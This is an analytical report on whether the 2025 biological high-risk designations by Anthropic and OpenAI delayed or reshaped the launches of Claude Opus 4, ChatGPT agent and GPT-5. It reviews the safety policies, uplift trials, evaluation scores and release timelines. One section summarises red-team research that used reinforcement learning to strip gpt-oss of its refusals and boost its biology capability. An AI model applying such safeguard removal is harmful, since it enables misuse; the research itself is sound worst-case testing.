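# Did the 2025 high-risk biological designations delay or reshape frontier model launches?

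## What the designations were and what they required before launch

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each publishes a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and commits the company to specific protections before it releases a model with those abilities. Between May and August 2025, both companies for the first time treated new models as if they could help people make biological weapons. In this report, a "designation" is a company's decision to treat a model as having reached a danger threshold in its own policy, with or without conclusive evidence.

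Anthropic made the first designation on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under the baseline set, ASL-2. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document reporting the system's tests and safeguards, OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. On 7 August it launched GPT-5, which combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the High designation to the reasoning model.

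If policies require a company to build and test protections before releasing a product, the company might release it later or release less of it. How likely that is depends first on what the policies required.

### Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and governed the Opus 4 launch, though Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten it. Version 2.2 pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

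Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined in full. A model qualifies if it reflects a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic then carries out a full assessment, ideally within about a month. Staff map the likely routes to a weapon, test for the skills those routes demand, and forecast how far further training might raise the scores. They test a version of the model without refusal training, known as a helpful-only model, because an attacker might steal the model or find a jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets past its safeguards.

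Anthropic must then show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that judgement. Before deploying a model, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Reaching CBRN-3 triggers a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and a deployment standard, which protects against misuse by customers. To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria:

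1. Map the ways in which an attacker could use the deployed system to cause a catastrophe, and revise the map when necessary.
2. Build several layers of defence, so that an attempt that slips past one layer can meet another.
3. Show through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that goes far beyond what other tools offer.
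4. Show that it can find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from adding meaningfully to the danger.
5. Decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within acceptable risk, and review that evidence regularly.
6. Set rules for giving trusted users a version with looser safeguards, and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, make up the difference.
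7. Document how the model meets all of this when it runs on a partner company's platform.

Anthropic makes its case in a Safeguards Report, and the same two officials decide whether it is good enough. They also need an assessment confirming that the model does not require ASL-4, the next level up. If the safeguards are not ready, the policy does not automatically stop the launch, because the two officials may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or sending questions in one field to a weaker model. If those measures are also inadequate, Anthropic must replace a model already in use with one below the threshold.

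### OpenAI's policy

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, follows a similar sequence. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Specialists call this gain "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than with other resources. The framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so help that a rival's chatbot already provides still counts. OpenAI uses "novice" more narrowly than usual, to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, whereas Fortune (2025) described the worry that June as models that could enable people with no scientific background.

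Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it, having chosen in advance which scores indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Its findings are recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse that decision.

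A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI must argue that every plausible route to severe harm is blocked because users cannot extract the dangerous help, monitoring would stop them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Its framework gives examples of suitable measures, but they are not meant as a checklist, and OpenAI has no fixed list comparable to Anthropic's seven criteria.

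One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic's policy is similarly vague, as a footnote to the red-teaming criterion leaves unspecified the hours of testing, the testers' level of access and the pass mark. Under such requirements, a cautious company could keep testing for months, while a hurried one could decide that it had done enough. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

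### Designation without proof

Neither company claimed that its models had crossed the capability threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 and could not rule it out. OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" for either of its launches, and its reasons for the two designations differed. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that a series of small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. For gpt-5-thinking, which it still placed "on the cusp", it mainly wanted the organisation to be ready for stronger updates to the same model.

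Anthropic's policy provides for a period, possibly a long one, in which models are not demonstrably near a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described the policy as allowing it to "err on the side of caution", but also stated the stricter rule that it must apply the higher protections if it has not yet established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Although the designation was precautionary, Anthropic could not have launched Opus 4 under ordinary ASL-2 protections without breaking its own policy once the tests had failed to clear the model.

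OpenAI's framework has no such clause, but several looser provisions leave room for precaution. OpenAI bases the finding on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent to other developers as an example of precaution.

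Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 on launch day and reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if the baseline protections turned out to be enough. In its reasoning about GPT-5, OpenAI looked ahead to more capable models, and it was still treating new releases as High in biology in August 2026.

### Delayed, reshaped or accompanied

A designation can affect a launch in three ways, and a single launch may show more than one of them.

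A launch was *delayed* if the public got the model later than it would have without the designation. The most convincing evidence would be an announced date, a launch after that date, and a company statement that biological safeguards were the reason. Each of these is much weaker alone. Companies also miss dates because they run short of computing capacity or because a product has bugs. A press report of an internal date may be the only record of a plan, but internal dates move often, and the people who leak them may have their own motives. If a company gives a reason for a delay but no planned date, the length of the delay remains unknown.

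A launch was *reshaped* if the designation changed what the company released or who could use it. The company might have held back one model from a family, removed a function, or restricted the product to a narrower group such as vetted organisations. These changes are easier to spot than a delay, because anyone can compare the product with its predecessors and with what the company had announced. The motive is harder to establish, because companies also drop functions to protect privacy or save money, and they often give new products to paying customers first. A missing function is therefore good evidence of reshaping only when something ties it to biological risk.

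A launch was *accompanied* if it went ahead as planned, with the same models, functions and users, and the company added safeguards around it. One such safeguard is a real-time classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs as they occur and can block them. Outsiders can confirm the safeguards from a system card, but they have far more trouble confirming that everything else stayed as planned. The line between accompanied and reshaped launches is also somewhat arbitrary, since a filter that blocks a virologist's legitimate question changes the product for that virologist. Filters count as accompaniment here as long as the same people can use the same functions for almost everything else.

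On paper, both policies favor adding safeguards alongside a launch over delaying it or changing the product. None of Anthropic's seven criteria requires removing a function or waiting for a set period, and Anthropic commits to choosing, among interim measures that are safe enough, the one that changes customers' experience least. The clearest pressure on the form of the product is in a footnote, according to which the red-teaming criterion may be impossible to meet if the company releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation. OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but it can ask for more testing, which takes time, or propose different deployment conditions, which could alter the product. Both companies say they will not release a model until they judge its protections sufficient, so late work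 on those protections can still delay a launch.

### The launch that would have happened otherwise

Measuring any of these effects requires comparing the actual launch with the one that would have happened without the designation, and outsiders can observe only the actual launch. The companies keep their schedules private. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, but not its planned launch dates. Its system cards summarize fuller internal reports on the safeguards.

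The designations also did not surprise the companies that made them. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives already expected coming models to reach the High level, and Anthropic had decided after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to prepare stronger protections for the next one. Any plan made after that probably included time for the safeguards. If the work took extra weeks, the companies could have built them into the schedule long before anyone outside heard of a date, and there may never have been a plan without those weeks.

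It is also unclear what a designated launch should be compared with. A designation can only add work compared with releasing a model known to be harmless, but the companies' models had an uncertain status. Anthropic observed that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. It could have held Opus 4 back until the tests gave a clear answer, but it avoided that wait by applying ASL-3 straight away, and it argued that moving early "simplifies model releases". Compared with waiting for certainty, a precautionary designation might even have brought a launch forward.

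Finally, the same few people make the final decisions about danger, safeguards and release. At Anthropic they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate. They could make all three decisions together. A system card published on launch day records that the safeguards were sufficient by that date, which is equally consistent with the company delaying the launch until the safeguards were ready and with it finishing them to meet a planned date.

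## The evidence behind the designations, and when they were made

Designating a model because of an alarming test result can delay its launch, since the company may not have the required safeguards yet. A company that waits to designate the model until the safeguards are ready doesn't have to hold the launch for them. Which of these better describes 2025 depends on what the companies' tests found and how far the results differed from those of earlier models they had released without a designation.

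### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its results in the system card for the Claude 4 models. Most of its biological tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold but a high score does not prove that it is above. Proving that would require "rule-in" tests, which are harder to run because they usually involve human participants. Anthropic measures success against what people could have achieved with the tools available in 2023.

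The trial that came closest to the wording of the threshold tested whether Opus 4 helps people plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they dealt with the main steps. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times.

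Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of five times or more as significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right, given how small the groups were. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and moving the two averages to opposite ends of their margins gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. However, every participant's plan had critical failures, so even a much higher score did not mean a workable plan.

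Few developers had run a comparable trial. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven AI companies. One part of that comparison, *Human uplift trials* (2025), credits only Anthropic with reporting such a trial.

Opus 4 came closer to the threshold on two long tasks in which the model had to use software tools to plan the acquisition of a virus. Anthropic had developed the tasks with Deloitte and two biosecurity specialists, SecureBio and Signature Science. A score below 50% would have ruled out the model being over the threshold, a score above 80% pointed towards it being over, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other, based on whether at least one of five attempts succeeded. Although the first score was above 80%, Anthropic concluded only that the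 results increased its level of concern. Taking the best of five attempts does inflate a model's score. On a different biology test, Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of several answers was correct.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model over three days, using versions with and without refusal training. They reported that it substantially increased risk at certain steps toward a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic wrote in its report on the ASL-3 protections that some outside testers found Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from any model they had previously tested.

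Other results had barely changed since Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. However, the company thought the grading of this test was unreliable. Opus 4 also beat the average expert on a virology test with images, but so had Sonnet 3.7, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

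Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) found no strong evidence in existing tests that AI lets amateurs develop biological weapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little, but it considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the decision as precautionary.

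### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had a smaller rise to cite. ChatGPT agent is most naturally compared with o3, a reasoning model in the same family that OpenAI had released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, posted on 18 June 2025, described o3 as below the High threshold but gave no test result that placed it there.

According to OpenAI's system card, eight members of SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and found it roughly as capable as o3, except on tasks where it helps to find and combine many sources. They picked ten questions from an extremely difficult biology test, choosing ones that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The selection was sensible because SecureBio wanted to know whether the agent could answer questions that o3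 could not, but it left out questions that o3 already handled well, so the gap across the whole test was probably narrower.

The agent's virology scores did not improve. SecureBio gave it 15 questions that o3 tended to fail, and the agent failed them too. When OpenAI ran a larger set of 350 virology questions, also from SecureBio, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 general-purpose model, beat the human average of 40% on that set, so a high score was weak evidence of new capability. Some of SecureBio's other results probably understate the agent's abilities, because the product seemed to change during two of the tests. It began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches, and its scores then fell below o3's.

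OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a ten-point scale. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, since these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. That places them somewhat above the novices whom the High threshold concerns. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. However, the experts did worry about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

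OpenAI ran the one study with actual novices on a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent to test its safeguards, so the results are easy to misread. Participants in the main wave were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not in biology. After at least a day of getting used to the agent, each took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a biological threat. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and also had the agent for one of them. The average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one subject, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other.

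OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that. The one-sided p-values were 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the data are fairly good evidence against a large effect. The effect could still be modest, and the gain of almost six points on the first subject may reflect that. A weak result from a product with safeguards also cannot show that the underlying model was harmless.

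### GPT-5's reasoning model

SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking as well, and OpenAI published the scores beside those of o3. The human experts answered questions tailored to their own specialities.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | none given |

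The helpful-only versions were also close. On a long virology task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830, and SecureBio's testers found the two broadly similar when they questioned them by hand. xAI's Grok 4 was in the same range on most of the tests. OpenAI's own evaluations gave similar results. In its new set of questions, scientists described experiments that had gone wrong and the model had to find the mistake. On these, gpt-5-thinking came first, one percentage point ahead of o3, while o3 remained the best model on an older set about practical know-how.

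These comparisons show how little changed between April and August, but not whether either model was above the threshold. o3 might already have qualified when measured against OpenAI's 2021 baseline. All the models in the table did much better than experts on the tests that had an expert score, but it is hard to know what such scores mean for a novice who has to do the work by hand.

### Evidence from a laboratory

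Anthropic had studied this in 2024, in a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. By September 2025 it was helping to sponsor a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

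Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial with funding from both organisations. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus, using harmless substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Opus 4 and o3 were available from the start, but GPT-5 only became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, so the trial is much more informative about Opus 4 and o3.

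Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

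If the models had been turning novices into competent virologists, a trial of this size should have detected it. The top of the estimated range is slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic treats as acceptable, though marks for a written plan and success rates in a laboratory are different measures. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

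A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

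Results from work on a computer look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale AI, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. AI therefore seems to help a lot with knowledge and planning, but in mid-2025 it helped little or not at all at the laboratory bench. That makes it less likely that Opus 4 or o3 had clearly crossed the threshold. But even if the laboratory result had arrived before the launch, it probably would not have let Anthropic rule out, under its own policy, that Opus 4 had crossed it.

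### Were the safeguards ready first?

If the threshold was still in doubt nine months later, the test results alone can hardly explain why the companies designated these models and not earlier ones. The companies may have designated models when they had the accompanying safeguards in place.

OpenAI's wording supports this. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI described its previous models as already "on the cusp" of High, though it had designated none of them. Three weeks later it also described gpt-5-thinking as on the cusp, but designated it High. Since gpt-5-thinking scored about the same as o3 and had the same description, something other than measured capability must have changed.

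By 18 June, OpenAI was running first versions of its High safeguards on o3 and other models, and using the experience to improve its technical systems and fix problems in human review. OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The first designation came a month later. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking dated 26 July, nine days after the High safeguards went into service on ChatGPT agent.

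Anthropic's decision to prepare stronger protections after Sonnet 3.7 likewise came before it could have finished evaluating Opus 4. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they became necessary, and to start early on improving them, which it expected to take several rounds. It had also seen Sonnet 3.7 improve on tasks related to biological weapons, so the decision rested on some evidence about capability, though from the previous model.

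OpenAI's argument about accumulated gains is a serious reply to all this. If models improve in small steps, any threshold will separate two models with similar scores, so the first one designated will look much like its predecessor. ChatGPT agent was also better than o3 at retrieving and analysing many sources, an ability SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The argument is less convincing for gpt-5-thinking, which showed almost no measurable gain and which OpenAI designated mainly with later updates in mind. Still, OpenAI had just designated one model of roughly o3's strength, and it would have been awkward to release another without the same treatment.

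Test results mattered more for Opus 4, which scored well above Sonnet 3.7 on weapons planning and virus acquisition. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ordinary ASL-2 protections because its scores were lower, even though the company had the ASL-3 safeguards ready. If only readiness had mattered, Anthropic could have designated both models.

The readiness explanation is strongest for GPT-5 and plausible for ChatGPT agent. For Opus 4, it explains why the protections existed by May, but Anthropic used the scores to decide which model needed them. Early preparation makes a designation less likely to delay a launch, but the preparation itself can still run late. According to Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company was still finalising its safety measures in May, the month of the launch. "We really don't want to impact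 customers," Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine at the time.

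## Whether any launch date moved

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said that biological safeguards delayed Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. The only model OpenAI publicly postponed for safety testing in summer 2025 was gpt-oss, which anyone can download and which OpenAI never designated as high-risk for biology.

| Launch in 2025 | Plan the company had announced | Actual date | Company's reason for a delay |
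|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None for the model, but a developer conference on 22 May | 22 May | No delay announced |
| ChatGPT agent | None | 17 July | No delay announced |
| GPT-5 | "Months" away in February, "a few months" away in April | 7 August | Quality, integration, computing capacity |
| gpt-oss | June, then the week of 14 July | 5 August | A research result, then safety tests |

### Claude Opus 4

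On 3 April 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would hold its first developer conference, Code with Claude, in San Francisco on 22 May. The company promised workshops and a look at its product roadmap but did not mention a new model. Constellation Research reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and a set of developer tools at the event.

Anthropic probably picked the conference date with the new models in mind, since it would want something to show developers. If so, it kept to its plan, even though it was still finalising the safeguards in May. But it hadn't promised anyone a model. It could have launched only Sonnet 4 and the developer tools, and few people outside the company would have known that Opus 4 was missing. It might also have hoped to release Opus 4 in April and settled on the conference once it saw how much work remained. The announcement makes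 a slip after 3 April look unlikely, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had planned an earlier release.

The time between releases gives a rough check on whether Claude Opus 4 was delayed. Opus 4, the first model Anthropic launched with ASL-3 protections, came out 87 days after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was released on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's three previous gaps between major releases were all longer: 108 days from the Claude 3 family to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 124 days from there to an upgraded version of the same model, and 125 days from the upgrade to Sonnet 3.7. This is hard to reconcile with a delay of several months, but a shorter delay is possible, because Anthropic was growing fast and might have managed 70 days without the extra work. The comparison also depends on which model counts as the predecessor. The previous Opus model came out in March 2024, more than fourteen months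 before Opus 4, but most of that wait came before Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections.

Sonnet 4 is a better comparison, because it needed only the ASL-2 protections that Anthropic already had. If the ASL-3 work had been holding up Opus 4, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 by itself, but it launched both on the same day. The shared date doesn't rule out a delay of a week or two, since companies like to present a family of models together and the conference was a good occasion. A long delay would have meant keeping a finished Sonnet 4 from customers while competitors released their own models.

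### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch date for ChatGPT agent in advance, so there is no public date to compare with the actual launch. The closest it came to a forecast was a warning on 18 June that some of o3's successors would reach the High level. The agent became the first to do so 29 days later. OpenAI may have been holding the agent until its safeguards, already running on o3 in an early form, were good enough. Or it may have published the warning because a launch was close and it wanted to prepare the public. The dates fit both explanations, though the second seems more natural.

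GPT-5 had a much longer public history. On 12 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a roadmap on X in which GPT-5 would combine the company's separate lines of models, including o3, which OpenAI no longer planned to release by itself. When a user asked about timing, he said GPT-5 was months away. On 4 April he changed the plan and said OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, within a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 in a few months. He said OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had expected, had found it harder than it had thought to combine everything smoothly, and wanted enough computing capacity for the demand. In June he expected GPT-5 that summer. It launched on 7 August, 176 days after the first post and 125 days after the second.

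GPT-5's launch four months after April fits "a few months", so if it slipped, it slipped relative to the looser plan of February. None of the reasons Altman gave involved biology. Safety was not a reason OpenAI would have left out to avoid embarrassment, since Altman openly cited it when he postponed gpt-oss in July.

The change of plan may still have helped with the safeguards, which OpenAI did not use on a designated product until 17 July. If GPT-5 had been ready in May, OpenAI would have had to delay it, launch it with unfinished protections, or decide that it was not High. Because the other work lasted into August, OpenAI never faced that choice and could finish the safeguards without delaying the launch further.

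GPT-5 launched 21 days after ChatGPT agent. That is little time to design, build and test new protections, but OpenAI could adapt the ones it had just put in place for the agent. If a designation delayed any OpenAI launch, it therefore more likely delayed ChatGPT agent than GPT-5, but the agent's launch is also the least publicly documented.

The last outside tests of GPT-5's biological abilities came shortly before launch. SecureBio tested an ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking that OpenAI labelled 13 July and a helpful-only version labelled 26 July, 12 days before launch. In those 12 days, SecureBio had to run each evaluation ten times and question the model by hand, and OpenAI had to write up the results.

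The same list of scores includes a helpful-only version of o3 dated 3 April. OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April, so the gap for a model without a designation was 13 days. The dates in the list identify model versions and may not be when SecureBio received them. Other testing also took longer, such as the several weeks Microsoft's red team spent on successive versions of gpt-5-thinking. But the 12-day gap does not suggest that OpenAI set aside more time for this kind of test when it was about to designate a model.

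gpt-5-thinking may have needed less time before launch than o3. Once OpenAI had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High, a worrying score could not have changed the required safeguards unless it pointed to Critical, the framework's next level up. With o3, a bad last-minute result could have meant that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards for a model it was about to release.

### The model that OpenAI did postpone

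On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run or modify the model on their own machines. OpenAI planned to release it in June, but that month Altman delayed it for the first time, for reasons of research rather than safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) quotes him attributing the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing".

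The second came on 11 July. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025), that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

OpenAI planned a launch date for gpt-oss, released it later and said safety work was the reason. None of the three designated launches has that combination of evidence. Altman did not mention biology in the post, but the testing OpenAI later published was about biology and cybersecurity.

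In the week for which OpenAI had planned gpt-oss, it launched ChatGPT agent instead. It released a model that it treated as above the High threshold while holding back one that it would later judge to be below it. This makes sense because OpenAI keeps more control over a hosted model than over released weights. "This one can't be deprecated," wrote Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, about the open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Suppose three more weeks of testing would reveal a serious flaw. If a company launches a hosted model at once and keeps testing, attackers can use the flaw for three weeks, after which the company can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights at once, attackers can use the flaw for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

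The same lack of control made the High threshold far more important for gpt-oss. When a hosted model reaches High, OpenAI has to add filters and monitoring. Neither works on a model that runs on someone else's computer, and anyone with modest skill can train away its refusals. If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have had no obvious way to meet its own requirements and would probably have had to cancel the release or weaken the model.

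In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. They started with a nearly final version of the model and used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities.

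Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as good as possible at the biology a weapons maker would need. It trained with a web browser because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing raises scores on biological tests. The training material included public biology datasets, internal datasets on unwritten laboratory know-how, and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted mistakes for the model to find. They added the protocols because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

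The training greatly improved results on several tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average. It still could not match experts at fixing faulty protocols. Having several copies of the model answer the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

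Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that attackers could already download. The modified version scored about three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests than a model with a web browser from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They concluded that the release might add a little to what attackers could do, without advancing the frontier much. They had not given the competing models the same hostile training, so the real gap was probably smaller. On the other hand, they estimated what a skilled attacker could achieve with mid-2025 methods, and people will be able to apply better methods to the same weights for years.

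OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that even the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the unmodified model.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High, although it had also scored about the same as o3. OpenAI could defend both decisions. The modified gpt-oss was slightly weaker than o3 on most internal tests, and OpenAI had designated gpt-5-thinking mainly because of future updates, which it would not be making to the gpt-oss weights it had already released. But OpenAI took the cautious view of an uncertain result for gpt-5-thinking, where that meant adding filters, and not for gpt-oss,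 where it might have meant cancelling the release.

OpenAI seems to have done part of its testing during the postponement. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day of Altman's post. But OpenAI's internal comparison includes both Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which Alibaba released on 25 July, so OpenAI must have run some of its tests in the last eleven days before releasing its own model. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to re-examine its model the week Kimi K2 came out, since Kimi K2 was a strong new competitor, but it did carry out safety work of the kind Altman had announced.

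The gpt-oss postponement shows that OpenAI was willing to announce a safety delay, which makes a hidden one for GPT-5 somewhat less likely. The evidence is not strong, because Altman had to explain why gpt-oss would miss a date only days away. Nobody was expecting GPT-5 or ChatGPT agent on a particular day, so OpenAI could have held either for a few weeks without explanation.

### Delay that nobody would notice

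A company that plans for safeguard work from the start may set a later launch date to allow for it and still meet that date. If staff do the work while the model is being trained, the launch need not move at all, but they have less time for other projects.

Anthropic meant to avoid a visible delay. "We're trying to be proactively prepared," Kaplan told TIME in the weeks before the launch. Perrigo also reported the company's argument that its policy gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, because it would lose customers if it could not release new models. The policy creates that pressure only if people at Anthropic believe that missing safeguards would delay a launch. If the policy worked well, the model would launch on time, but it would also launch on time if the policy had no influence on the schedule.

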